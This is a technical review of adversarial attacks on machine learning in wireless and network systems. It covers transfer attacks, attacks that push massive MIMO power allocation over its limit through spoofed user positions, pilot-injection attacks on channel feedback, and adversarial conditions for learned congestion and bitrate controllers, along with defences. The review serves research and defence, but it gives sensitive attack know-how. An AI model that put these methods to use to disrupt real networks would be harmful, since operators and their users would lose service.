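The four-way design suits network data, but the success rates from deepfake detection don't apply to it. A traffic attacker has to produce valid packets and so has less freedom than an image attacker, who can change every pixel slightly. Most of the deepfake detectors also started from widely used image models, and a traffic classifier trained from scratch may have less in common with an attacker's surrogate model.

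That could change if operators start building their classifiers on the same public pretrained model. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining helped attacks transfer even when architecture and training data differed. An attacker could download the same model, add a classifier for the same task, and use the result as a surrogate that resembles many targets. Keeping the final classifier secret would then protect it less than an operator might expect.

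Serrano and colleagues kept class balance fixed in the deepfake experiments, but it probably deserves more attention on networks. Malicious flows and jammed signals are rare in ordinary operation, yet researchers often train models on equal numbers of malicious and ordinary examples. A surrogate trained that way may have a different decision boundary from a target trained on realistic traffic. This could make transfer easier or harder, depending on which boundary is stricter.

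Attacks can transfer between models trained on separately collected traffic for the same task. NetGuise showed this with surrogate models against a censor's classifiers, although its high success rates also depended on knowing the packets in advance.

### How much newer attacks improve transfer

Many papers claim better transfer than their predecessors, but they often use different models, budgets or baselines. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the 2023 survey) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared methods of the same type under common settings. Each gradient-based attack used the same 1,000 images, the same surrogate model (a ResNet-50), a budget of 16/255 and normally ten steps. The targets were convolutional networks, vision transformers (a newer type of image model)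 and five defences.

The table shows some gradient-based attacks. MI-FGSM, an older method that many later papers use as a baseline, keeps a running average of the gradients to steady the direction of its updates. The third column excludes the surrogate model, which the published averages include.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average on the 12 other models and defences | Success on a vision transformer (ViT) |
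|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 33.1% | 14.5% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4% | 26.7% | 9.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 48.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 65.4% | 46.3% |

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate but transfers less often than single-step FGSM, so success on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict transfer. I-FGSM's repeated steps exploit details of the surrogate that the other models don't share.

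Some claimed advances did not outperform MI-FGSM under equal conditions. At least three newer methods, including VA-I-FGSM, did worse, and another did no better. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies may have made unfair comparisons. Other methods did improve transfer. GRA's average success rate on the other models was about twice MI-FGSM's, and its success rate on the vision transformer was about three times as high. For image classifiers, these results support the 2023 forecast that attacks would transfer better between architectures.

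Attacks with the same number of steps can still differ in computing time. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from points around the current image, so each of its ten steps requires more computation.

Newer attacks made less progress against the benchmark's adversarially trained target. FGSM succeeded 40.0% of the time, MI-FGSM 40.6% and GRA 49.7%. Since the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, many of these successes may be mistakes the target would have made without an attack.

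Researchers continue to report large gains in transfer. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distort the image as if the camera had moved and compute gradients on many such versions. In their own test, adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled a transformer 49.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% for MI-FGSM. More flexible distortions had lower success rates, 23.0% and 37.5%.

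This advance relies on the fact that an object in a picture remains the same object when the viewpoint changes. A list of packet sizes has no viewpoint, so an equivalent attack on traffic would need other changes that preserve a flow's meaning, such as slight variations in delay, and someone would have to test whether they help. For spectrograms, a small shift in time or frequency might work.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

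Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but it may also make the model a better surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this with 36 image-model architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Their main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

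| Surrogate | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 6 percentage points more than attacks from a standard surrogate did. For adversarially trained targets, the difference was 35 points. These targets resisted attacks from standard surrogates comparatively well but were highly vulnerable to attacks from adversarially trained ones.

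Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on features that other models also use. They compared which pixels influenced two versions of the same network when each classified an image of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. Disturbing the ostrich's shape should make many models misclassify it, whereas changing its feather texture may affect only a few. In the first-order formula, adversarial training would increase the cosine between the models' gradients.

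This explanation is plausible, but selected pictures can only illustrate it, not prove it, and Awad and colleagues did not measure the cosines. Attacks also transferred well between similar standard models, for instance from a small DenseNet to a larger one, so adversarial training is only one way for models to acquire shared weaknesses.

Awad and colleagues trained the models against changes of up to 2/255 but attacked them with changes of up to 16/255. Even at 5/255, white-box PGD reduced many of the adversarially trained models to between 5% and 13% accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle attacks within the 2/255 limit used in training. Many of these models were also only 57% to 69% accurate on unaltered images, so some of the errors would have occurred without an attack.

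Awad and colleagues see publishing a robust model as a risk to other systems, because attackers can use it as a surrogate. For networks, this risk would matter most if several operators adopted similar adversarially trained classifiers. It is uncertain whether network traffic has shared features comparable to the shape of an ostrich in images. Defenders can test for this risk by including adversarially trained surrogates, since standard surrogates alone could make the target look much safer than it is.

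### What a tester can and cannot bound

If a tester finds that examples from one surrogate fool a target 40% of the time, that rate is a minimum for what an attacker could achieve on similar inputs, because the attacker could build the same surrogate and use the same method. Another surrogate or attack might succeed more often. The gap that Mamede and colleagues found between a random surrogate and the best one for each image shows how far a test with one surrogate can underestimate an attacker's success rate.

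Cox and Bunzel argue that no practical test can cover every surrogate and attack, because there are too many possible models and it is infeasible to find every region where their weaknesses overlap with the target's. They also cite a proof that an optimisation problem involving outliers is computationally intractable, but this is weaker support because the proof doesn't directly concern adversarial examples transferred to a finished model. The number of possible surrogates is reason enough to doubt that testing could be exhaustive.

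One proposal is to test a small but varied selection of surrogates. The tester feeds the same inputs to the target and each candidate, records each model's activations, and calculates how similar those activations are for every pair of inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the target's similarities with each candidate's and gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the two models represent the inputs in similar ways.

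According to the figures Cox and Bunzel cite, most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 for similarity to one another. They suggest treating surrogates above about 0.55 as similar to the target and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They also suggest testing with at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including at least one from each group. The similar ones should reveal attacks that transfer easily, while the dissimilar ones may expose weaknesses that the others miss. A regression model would then estimate the overall risk from the results.

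Cox and Bunzel present no experiments testing this procedure, so its estimates have no known margin of error. Even a good estimate would be an average over surrogates like those tested. It wouldn't account for an attacker who uses a different kind of attack or keeps trying surrogates until one works.

The procedure also compares activations, so it suits a radio classifier built from convolutional layers better than a decision tree or random forest, which doesn't have activations in the same sense. For tree-based detectors, a tester would have to choose varied surrogates by some other measure. Agreement on ordinary inputs is easy to measure, but it predicted the success of the O-RAN clones poorly.

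A defender can put an upper bound on the success of transfer attacks without considering surrogates. If a proof shows that no change within a budget ε can alter the model's output for an input, then no change within that budget transferred from any surrogate can alter it either. A strong white-box attack is a practical substitute for the proof, but it does not guarantee an upper bound.

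## Attacks on power allocation and channel feedback

Models for power allocation and channel feedback produce numbers that are slightly off even without an attack, so researchers have to decide what counts as harm. They can check whether the output breaks a rule, such as a limit on transmit power. They can also measure the data rate that users lose, or the distance between the output and the correct answer. For learned radio receivers, Wang and colleagues cite an attack that raises the share of wrongly received bits. How severe an attack appears can depend on which measure is used.

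### Predicting power from positions

A massive MIMO base station divides a limited amount of transmit power among its users. More power for one user strengthens that user's signal but interferes with everyone else's. For user k in cell j, the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio is

γⱼₖ = ρⱼₖ · aⱼₖ / (Σₗ Σᵢ ρₗᵢ · bₗᵢⱼₖ + σ²)

Here ρⱼₖ is the user's power, a is the average gain of the wanted signal, b is the average gain of each interfering signal, and σ² is the noise. The base stations look for the powers that

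maximise Πⱼ Πₖ γⱼₖ subject to Σₖ ρⱼₖ ≤ P_max in every cell

Multiplying the ratios protects weak users, since the product would be zero if anyone got no power.

Conventional solvers can find these powers, but they may be too slow to keep up with users' movements. In 2018, Sanguinetti and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the solver's answers from the users' positions alone. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a reduction in running time of up to 99.9% with this approach.

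*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) attacked these networks using the public data and designs. The simulated area has four square cells, each 250 metres wide with a 100-antenna base station and five users. Each cell has its own neural network, which takes the coordinates of all 20 users (40 numbers) and outputs the powers for its own five users and their total (six numbers). The power limit, P_max, is 500 milliwatts. The small version of the network has 6,981 parameters and the large one has 202,373.

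The researchers also compared two kinds of precoding, which weights the antennas' signals to steer them towards users. Maximum-ratio (MR) precoding makes each user's own signal as strong as possible, while M-MMSE precoding also takes interference into account.

### Pushing the total over the limit

The attacker shifts the reported positions to raise the predicted total for one cell:

maximise Sⱼ(x + δ) = Σₖ ρ̂ⱼₖ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

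The attack succeeds if Sⱼ exceeds P_max, which makes the allocation infeasible. The attacker uses Sⱼ as the loss and doesn't need to know the correct powers, because Sⱼ contains only the network's own predictions. FGSM moves every coordinate by ε in one step, while PGD takes 40 steps of one centimetre. With ε = 0.1 metres, a user appears to move by at most √2 · 0.1 metres, or about 14 centimetres.

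Manoj and colleagues tested 500 user layouts for which every network stayed within the limit before the attack. The table shows the share of infeasible outputs over all four cells. For comparison, they also moved the users the same distance in random directions.

| Network | Precoding | Largest shift per user | Infeasible after random shifts | Infeasible after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MR | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
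| Small | MR | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Small | M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Large | MR | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Large | MR | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

(The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 86%, but its text reports the 90% in the last row.)

The large network predicts the optimal powers more accurately but is also easier to attack. At a shift of 28 centimetres, M-MMSE precoding is more vulnerable than MR precoding. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021) say this is because networks trained for M-MMSE predict total powers closer to P_max, so a smaller perturbation takes them over it.

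The same explanation casts doubt on the success rate as a measure of harm. Outputs of 501 and 900 milliwatts both count as successes, and Manoj and colleagues don't report how far the outputs exceeded the limit. The rate also counts a separate attack on each cell, with its own false positions. If all four networks receive the same positions, one set of shifts would have to work for all of them, which is harder.

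### A two-user example

Suppose a network can divide up to 500 milliwatts between two users on a straight road, and it assigns 250 to user 1 and 245 to user 2. Moving user 1 one metre further along the road would raise user 1's power by 20 milliwatts and lower user 2's by 5, so the total would rise by 15. Moving user 2 one metre further would raise user 1's power by 8 milliwatts and lower user 2's by 20, so the total would fall by 12. The attacker may shift each position by 0.2 metres.

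| Shift of user 1 | Shift of user 2 | Power for user 1 | Power for user 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 250 | 245 | 495 |
| +0.2 m | +0.2 m | 255.6 | 240 | 495.6 |
| −0.2 m | +0.2 m | 247.6 | 242 | 489.6 |
| −0.2 m | −0.2 m | 244.4 | 250 | 494.4 |
| +0.2 m | −0.2 m | 252.4 | 248 | 500.4 |

FGSM produces the shift in the last row, the only one that breaks the limit. A random shift has a one-in-four chance of breaking it. With 40 coordinates, there are about a trillion combinations of directions, and in most of them the effects largely cancel. This is why random shifts of the same size did so much less damage in the experiments.

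The infeasible allocation in the last row is harmless in practice. Multiplying both powers by 500/500.4 gives 252.2 and 247.8, which leaves both users slightly better off than before the attack.

A stronger attack might make the network output 420 and 180, a total of 600. Rescaling restores the total by reducing these to 350 and 150, but it keeps the wrong proportions, so the allocation is valid but poor. If interference is negligible and the signals are strong, a user's rate changes by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new power to old. User 1 gains log₂(350/250), about 0.49 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, while user 2 loses about 0.71.

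### How much data rate the attack costs

Millán Santos and colleagues suggested rescaling as a defence but did not test it. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022) tested it in a follow-up study, *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*. They changed the attacker's goal to reducing the users' combined data rate. The attacker approximates this by minimising the predicted total power. All the outputs stay below the power limit, so a check for excessive power would not detect the attack, and clipping at the limit would not change the outputs.

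For the small network with MR precoding and ε = 0.5, the median combined rate fell from about 50 to below 45 bits per second per hertz. Over the simulated 20 MHz of bandwidth, that is about 1,000 to 900 megabits per second, shared by 20 users. A loss of about 10% is serious for an operator, but much less dramatic than the 67% of outputs that were infeasible for the same network at ε = 0.4.

Rescaling can also raise powers that are too low, since the best allocation normally uses the whole power budget. Manoj and colleagues found that rescaling alone recovered only part of the lost rate, but they plot the amount without giving a number. Combining rescaling with adversarial training reduced the loss to about 1 bit per second per hertz, or 2%.

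PGD was barely more harmful than FGSM in this test. If PGD again took 40 one-centimetre steps, it could move a coordinate by only 40 of the permitted 50 centimetres, whereas FGSM used all 50. More steps might therefore have reduced the rate further.

### Attacking without the users' positions

The white-box attacker has to know where all 20 users are. According to Millán Santos and colleagues, listening to unencrypted broadcasts reveals only the rough area a phone is in, and sending it messages through a social app can narrow its location to a cell. A more precise position requires impersonating parts of the network and asking phones for measurement reports, which the team considers too complicated to be a reasonable part of this attack.

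They therefore computed universal perturbations, which shift each user by the same amount whatever the layout. Their faster method works as follows:

1. Take 1,500 random layouts from the training data and compute the gradient of the total power for each.
2. Stack the gradients into a matrix and find its first principal direction, v₁, which captures what the gradients have most in common.
3. Shift every coordinate by ε in the direction of v₁, so that δ = ε · sign(v₁).

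The method worked better than one that adds up the smallest successful shift for each layout, and took about 6 minutes per cell instead of 48. On the small network, universal perturbations made up to 60% of outputs infeasible in a white-box attack, and up to 40% when the attacker computed them on the large network. The tests allowed ε up to 1 metre, and the largest shifts presumably produced the highest rates. Millán Santos and colleagues ran each method repeatedly, for example 50 times, and kept the perturbation that caused the most infeasible outputs. If they chose it using the test layouts, the rates are somewhat too high.

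Results on the transfer of ordinary per-layout attacks are inconsistent. In the 2021 study, examples from the small network transferred to the large one with MR precoding, where 25% of outputs were infeasible at ε = 0.2, against 9% for random shifts. With M-MMSE precoding, they did no better than random shifts. At ε = 0.3, the success rate with M-MMSE was 11% in the 2021 study but 20% to 30% in the 2022 study, although the networks had the same architectures and training data. Manoj and colleagues acknowledge that they need more models and repeated runs. Both studies trained the surrogate on the target's training data, so the results don't cover an attacker who has to collect separate data.

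### Who could move the users?

Manoj and colleagues suggest satellite spoofing, in which the attacker broadcasts fake navigation signals so that phones calculate the wrong position. They argue that the base station wouldn't detect the attack, because GPS positions are often wrong by up to a couple of metres and the attack shifts the calculated positions by less than 71 centimetres.

This argument also weakens the attack, because ordinary errors that are larger than the attacker's shifts will often cancel them out. The attacker would have to give 20 phones separate false positions with an accuracy that GPS doesn't provide. The networks are also fragile without an attacker. In the 2022 study, random shifts of 42 centimetres produced infeasible outputs in 15% of cases with the large network and MR precoding. An operator would have to fix this before using such a network.

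An attacker inside the system that collects the positions could alter them precisely, and with a universal perturbation would not need to read them first. But an attacker with that much access might also be able to change the powers directly, much as the malicious O-RAN apps could replace a measurement. A dishonest user is in some ways a more plausible attacker, since a phone can easily report a false position. However, the phone controls only two of the 40 coordinates, and its owner would probably want more power for it rather than an infeasible total. None of these studies tested an attack by a dishonest user.

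### Retraining the power network or cleaning its input

For adversarial training, Manoj and colleagues used PGD to alter the training positions, then trained a new network to predict the correct powers from the altered positions. The table shows the share of infeasible outputs under white-box PGD before and after this training.

| Network | Precoding | ε | Standard training | Adversarial training |
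|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 58% | at most 13% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 91% | 20–25% |
| Small | MR | 0.3 | 48% | below 1.5% |
| Large | MR | 0.3 | 96% | 12–18% |

(The ranges in the last column cover PGD and MI-FGSM together.)

Random shifts no longer caused any infeasible outputs, and Manoj and colleagues saw no loss of performance on unaltered positions. But the retrained networks may simply predict slightly lower totals. In the two-user example, a network with a target of 490 milliwatts instead of 495 would have withstood the attack, and 1% less power lowers a user's data rate by only about 0.015 bits per second per hertz. Such a safety margin might achieve much of the same result without adversarial training. The recovered data rate is better evidence that adversarial training helps, because a margin wouldn't correct the proportions.

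Sahay and colleagues left the power-allocation network unchanged and put a denoising autoencoder in front of it. This second neural network learns to restore altered positions and leave unaltered ones alone. They report that it outperformed earlier defences, stayed effective against large shifts and added little computation. They also argue that adversarial training overfits to the attack examples and loses accuracy on ordinary inputs, which conflicts with what Manoj and colleagues observed.

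The autoencoder has an unusually difficult task because a shifted position looks like any other position. Nothing about a position of 100.2 metres shows that the user is really at 100. The autoencoder can recover the original only by learning which way attacks on this particular power network tend to shift positions, and an attacker with a different goal might shift them the other way.

Manoj and colleagues had rejected such defences because attackers had beaten them in image classification. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge this but expect attackers on a wireless network to lack full knowledge of the base station's software, so they test against black-box and "semi-white box" attackers. It is therefore uncertain whether the defence would hold if the autoencoder leaked, since an attacker could then compute gradients through both networks together.

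### Errors in compressed channel feedback

To aim its signal at a phone, a base station needs an estimate of the channel, which is how the signal from each antenna changes on its way to the phone. In networks that use separate frequencies for signals to and from the phone, the base station can't measure this itself. It transmits known signals called pilots, and the phone estimates the channel from them and reports back. With many antennas the report is long, so researchers train an encoder in the phone to compress it into a short code and a decoder in the base station to reconstruct the report.

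The usual measure of success is the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), where H is the true channel and Ĥ the reconstruction:

NMSE = E[‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖²]

Researchers usually express it in decibels. At 0 dB, the base station would do equally well by assuming a channel of all zeros.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, attacked the code on its way to the base station. (They are a different group from the one behind NetMasquerade.) Their target was CsiNet, an early neural network for this task, which in the main experiment compresses 2,048 numbers to 512. The phone sends the code s as an analogue signal, and the attacker transmits a constant disturbance p at the same time. With the power of p fixed relative to s, the attacker chooses p to

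maximise ‖D(s + p) − H‖²

where D is the decoder. To find p, Liu and colleagues inserted a layer between the encoder and decoder that only adds a constant, froze everything else, and trained that layer to increase the error.

With only a thousandth of the code's power (−30 dB), the disturbance raised the NMSE by 14 dB, a factor of 25, for a version of CsiNet trained with light noise, and by 9 dB, a factor of about 8, for a version trained with stronger noise. Training with noise protected CsiNet well against random jamming but only slightly against the crafted disturbance. Versions that compressed the channel more were somewhat more robust, possibly because a decoder with a shorter code relies more on what it learned in training.

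This attack depends on analogue feedback. Digital systems convert the code to bits, and the receiver can detect errors and request the data again. A small disturbance then either has no effect or triggers a retransmission. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues from the same year that found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the study's conditions.

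### Corrupting the pilots

Zhai and colleagues attacked an earlier step by transmitting during the pilots, so that the phone estimates the channel incorrectly. The phone then compresses this estimate, and the network delivers it without bit errors.

Zhai and colleagues simulate a 32-antenna base station, a single-antenna phone and a 32-antenna attacker. The phone estimates the channel with a standard linear formula, and a transformer compresses the estimate to 208 bits. The attacker has white-box access to the formula, encoder, decoder and pilots, but doesn't know the current channel between the base station and the phone. A small neural network, the generator, produces the disturbance from random numbers and a learned template. It was trained over many simulated channels to maximise the final reconstruction error.

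The table shows results when the attacker transmits 40% as much energy as the pilots (−4 dB) and the direct path from attacker to phone is ten times as strong as the reflections. The data rate is what the base station achieves when it uses the reconstructed channel to aim its signal.

| Disturbance | NMSE at the phone | NMSE at the base station | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 dB | −10.83 dB | 3.290 |
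| Random noise | −16.30 dB | −10.31 dB | 3.277 |
| Random signal aimed at the phone | −2.73 dB | −4.45 dB | 2.988 |
| Universal, maximises the phone's error | 5.63 dB | −1.82 dB | 2.662 |
| Universal, maximises the base station's error | 2.89 dB | 0.62 dB | 2.421 |
| Generator | 2.80 dB | 0.84 dB | 2.429 |

The generator reduced the data rate by 26%, while random noise transmitted with the same energy reduced it by 0.4%. Part of this difference comes from aiming the signal at the phone. A random signal aimed this way reduced the rate by 9%, without any knowledge of the neural networks. It delivered almost the same energy to the phone as the generator's signal, so the rest of the difference comes from the shape of the waveform.

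Different attacks do the most damage to the phone's estimate and at the base station. Whether attacks are compared by NMSE or data rate can also change their ranking, though only slightly here. The generator causes a larger error at the base station than the universal disturbance in the row above it, but leaves a marginally higher data rate.

The phone's channel estimate is also a weak point, deteriorating from −22.75 dB to as much as 5.63 dB before any learned model is involved. In the last three rows, the base station's reconstruction is more accurate than the phone's estimate, presumably because the encoder and decoder have learned what ordinary channels look like and remove some of the disturbance. Zhai and colleagues tested only learned feedback, so it is unclear whether the same interference would degrade a conventional report more or less.

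The result also depends on a direct path between attacker and phone. Without one, the generator's attack reduced the data rate only to about 3.22. When the attacker knew the current channel from its own antennas to the phone, the rate fell to 2.32 even without a direct path, but such knowledge is hard to obtain.

### Why a smaller error may not restore the rate

As a defence, Zhai and colleagues retrained the encoder and decoder on a mixture of clean and attacked pilots. They updated the generator throughout, so the attack kept adapting to the defence. They then trained a new attack against each finished receiver. The table shows the results before and after retraining, averaged over three training runs.

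| Direct path relative to reflections | Attacker's energy relative to pilots | NMSE before → after | Data rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as strong | 40% | 0.84 → −2.31 dB | 2.429 → 2.586 |
| 10 times as strong | 100% | 4.64 → 1.36 dB | 1.684 → 2.251 |
| 2.5 times as strong | 40% | −0.20 → −2.72 dB | 2.527 → 2.555 |
| 2.5 times as strong | 100% | 3.85 → 0.06 dB | 1.822 → 2.294 |
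| No direct path | 40% | −8.39 → −10.81 dB | 3.217 → 3.293 |
| No direct path | 100% | −6.52 → −9.17 dB | 3.144 → 3.244 |

The error fell by 2.4 to 3.8 dB in every case, but the data rate often recovered much less. In the first row, retraining halved the error but recovered only 18% of the lost rate. In the third row, it recovered about 4%.

A decoder can reduce its squared error by outputting smaller values when the channel is uncertain. Outputting all zeros would score 0 dB, better than the 0.84 dB under attack, but would give the base station no information about where to aim. Data rate depends on the direction of the reconstructed channel, not its overall size. Another test supports this explanation. A receiver trained only on strongly attacked pilots had a smaller error under attack than one trained on the mixture (−0.72 dB against 1.31 dB), but its data rate was also lower (1.871 against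 2.266).

Updating the attack during training reduced the reconstruction error. With the stronger direct path and the attacker at 40%, the NMSE was −2.25 dB, compared with 1.15 dB after training against a fixed attack. Adding random noise during training hardly helped. The mixture made reconstruction about 2 dB less accurate when there was no attack. Zhai and colleagues also trained a separate receiver for each combination of channel and attack strength, but a real phone wouldn't know in advance which combination it would face.

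The simulated attack requires a powerful attacker, with an array as large as the base station's, a path to the phone that is equally strong on average, and precise synchronisation with the pilots. Such an attacker could also jam the data directly, but a brief attack on the pilots misdirects the base station's transmissions until the next channel report. Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the phone could detect the disturbance, though one with 40% of the pilots' energy may well be noticeable.

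### Semantic communication

Semantic communication extends learned compression by using one neural network in the transmitter to extract the meaning of a text or image and another in the receiver to reconstruct the content, without necessarily reproducing every bit. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nan and colleagues that introduced SemAdv, which generates disturbances for such systems from random inputs, and SemMixed, a defence that uses mixed training.

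If the transmitter sends the extracted features as an analogue signal, the system closely resembles CsiNet and probably shares its vulnerability to small disturbances. Sending the features as bits with error correction should help, as it does for channel feedback, but wouldn't protect against an attacker who alters the content before the encoder processes it. Success is also harder to define than for channel feedback, because changing one digit in a photographed price barely affects the squared error, even though that digit may be the only part of the image that matters to the recipient.

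## Attacks on learned congestion control and video streaming

An attack on one power allocation lasts only until the network computes the next, but a controller's mistakes last longer because each decision changes the situation it faces next. For example, a video player that picks too high a bitrate may drain its buffer and have nothing in reserve when the connection slows down.

Streaming players download video in chunks of a few seconds and choose a bitrate for each chunk. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture, but the chunk takes longer to arrive, and playback stalls if the buffer runs empty. Pensieve, a learned controller for this task, chooses among six bitrates from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Congestion control involves a similar loop. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018) describes a controller that chooses each sending rate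 from its recent history of feedback.

Because of this loop, an attacker can't treat the controller's inputs as independent. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) point out that PGD could produce inputs that show both near-capacity throughput and severe, persistent loss, which a real link can't produce together. Traffic attacks that ignore the rules for valid packets have the same flaw. Researchers therefore often change the network conditions instead and let those determine the controller's inputs.

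Harm is also harder to define than for a classifier, since a low score may only mean that the network was bad. The usual solution is to compare the controller with a better one under the same conditions. If e is a sequence of network conditions and J(π; e) is the total reward that controller π earns in it, the regret is

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

where π* is the best available controller for that sequence. Cutting the link lowers both terms and leaves little regret.

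### An adversary that looks for avoidable failures

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to generate network conditions in which a protocol performs badly even though good performance is possible. They applied it to video streaming and congestion control, and also used the conditions it found to make learned protocols more robust. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, write in *AdvNet* that the adversary worked in simulation and measured failure against a model of optimal performance.

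A short example shows what such an adversary can exploit. Suppose a player offers bitrates of 1, 2 and 4 Mbps in chunks of 4 seconds. A simple controller picks the highest bitrate that the bandwidth of the previous download could sustain, or the lowest if none qualifies. It starts with 4 seconds of video in the buffer, having just downloaded a 1 Mbps chunk. Hè and colleagues score Pensieve with a formula that, in megabits per second, gives each chunk

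score = b − 4.3 · r − |b − b′|

where b is the bitrate, r is the stall in seconds and b′ is the previous bitrate. The adversary sets the bandwidth for each download.

| Chunk | Bandwidth (Mbps) | Bitrate chosen (Mbps) | Download time | Stall | Score | Best bitrate (Mbps) | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 s | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 s | 9 s | −37.7 | 1 | 1 |
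| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 s | none | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 s | 9 s | −37.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 18 s | −76.4 | | 5 |

The controller always reacts one step late, so it requests a large chunk just as the link slows down. Its regret is 5 − (−76.4) = 81.4. Almost all of that regret comes from the order of the bandwidths. With the same four values in the order 1, 1, 4, 4, the controller never stalls and scores 4, while the best choices score 7.

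Video streamed over a constant bandwidth of 0.5 Mbps would also be unpleasant to watch. Every chunk would stall for 4 seconds, and the total would be −64.8. But no other choice of bitrates would do better, so the regret is zero and the adversary has found no fault in the controller.

### A stronger search in 2026

ReGuard, which Hè and colleagues built, provides the best evidence among recent attacks on learned controllers. It covers video streaming with Pensieve, congestion control with Sage, and load balancing with Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

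ReGuard also uses reinforcement learning to choose the conditions step by step. For Sage, the reference is whichever of three hand-written controllers (Cubic, BBR and NewReno) performs best under those conditions. Each controller runs in its own emulated network, so their packets don't mix, and every link change reaches all of them at the same time. For Pensieve, the reference is a planner that finds the best bitrates for the next few chunks.

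Hè and colleagues report that the three controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than was achievable in the conditions ReGuard found. In one scenario, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's. Pensieve tended to pick bitrates far above what the bandwidth could sustain, much like the simple controller in the example.

They call the result a certified lower bound on the worst case. If ẽ is the sequence that the search returns, then

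R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

where ε is how far the search fell short of the best sequence it could have found, and δ is the error from using an imperfect reference. The regret of any sequence is a lower bound on the worst case, so the useful part of the theorem is the claim that the bound is close. That depends on ε, which nobody knows for a search by reinforcement learning. The certificate proves that a controller can fail by at least this much, but it doesn't limit how badly it can fail.

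### Does retraining on the bad conditions help?

Hè and colleagues also ran Gilad and colleagues' method on the same three controllers, then tried several ways to repair them. The table shows the remaining performance gap, scaled for each scenario. Lower is better, but values can't be compared between controllers.

| Controller | Conditions | Original | Retrained on the same kind | Retrained on all kinds | With ReGuard's rules |
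|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | ordinary | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.459 |
| Pensieve | Gilad and colleagues | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Pensieve | ReGuard | 633 | 555 | 580 | 95 |
| Sage | ordinary | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.136 | 0.006 |
| Sage | Gilad and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.181 | 0.131 | 0.015 |
| Sage | ReGuard | 0.288 | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.058 |
| Park | ordinary | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
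| Park | Gilad and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Park | ReGuard | 0.335 | 0.177 | 0.135 | 0.091 |

The 2019 method exposed clear weaknesses in Sage and Park but hardly any in Pensieve. Random conditions produced a gap of 169 for Pensieve, almost 300 times the trained adversary's. The adversary's result is suspiciously poor, perhaps because the rerun allowed a narrower range of bandwidths. A few very slow downloads can cause long stalls that dominate the score.

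Retraining removed more than half of Park's gap under the 2019 method's conditions but barely changed Pensieve's. Retraining Sage on all kinds of scenario improved its performance under ReGuard's conditions but raised its gap under ordinary conditions from 0.009 to 0.136. An operator who did this would gain protection against rare events but get worse everyday performance.

The training procedure, more than the adversarial conditions, may have made Sage worse. Sage learns from recordings, and Hè and colleagues retrained it on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult scenarios, which contained few good decisions to learn from. If the ordinary conditions in the "same kind" column follow the same rule as the others, further training on ordinary recordings alone also made Sage worse. The result therefore doesn't refute Gilad and colleagues' finding that adversarial conditions can make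 learned protocols more robust.

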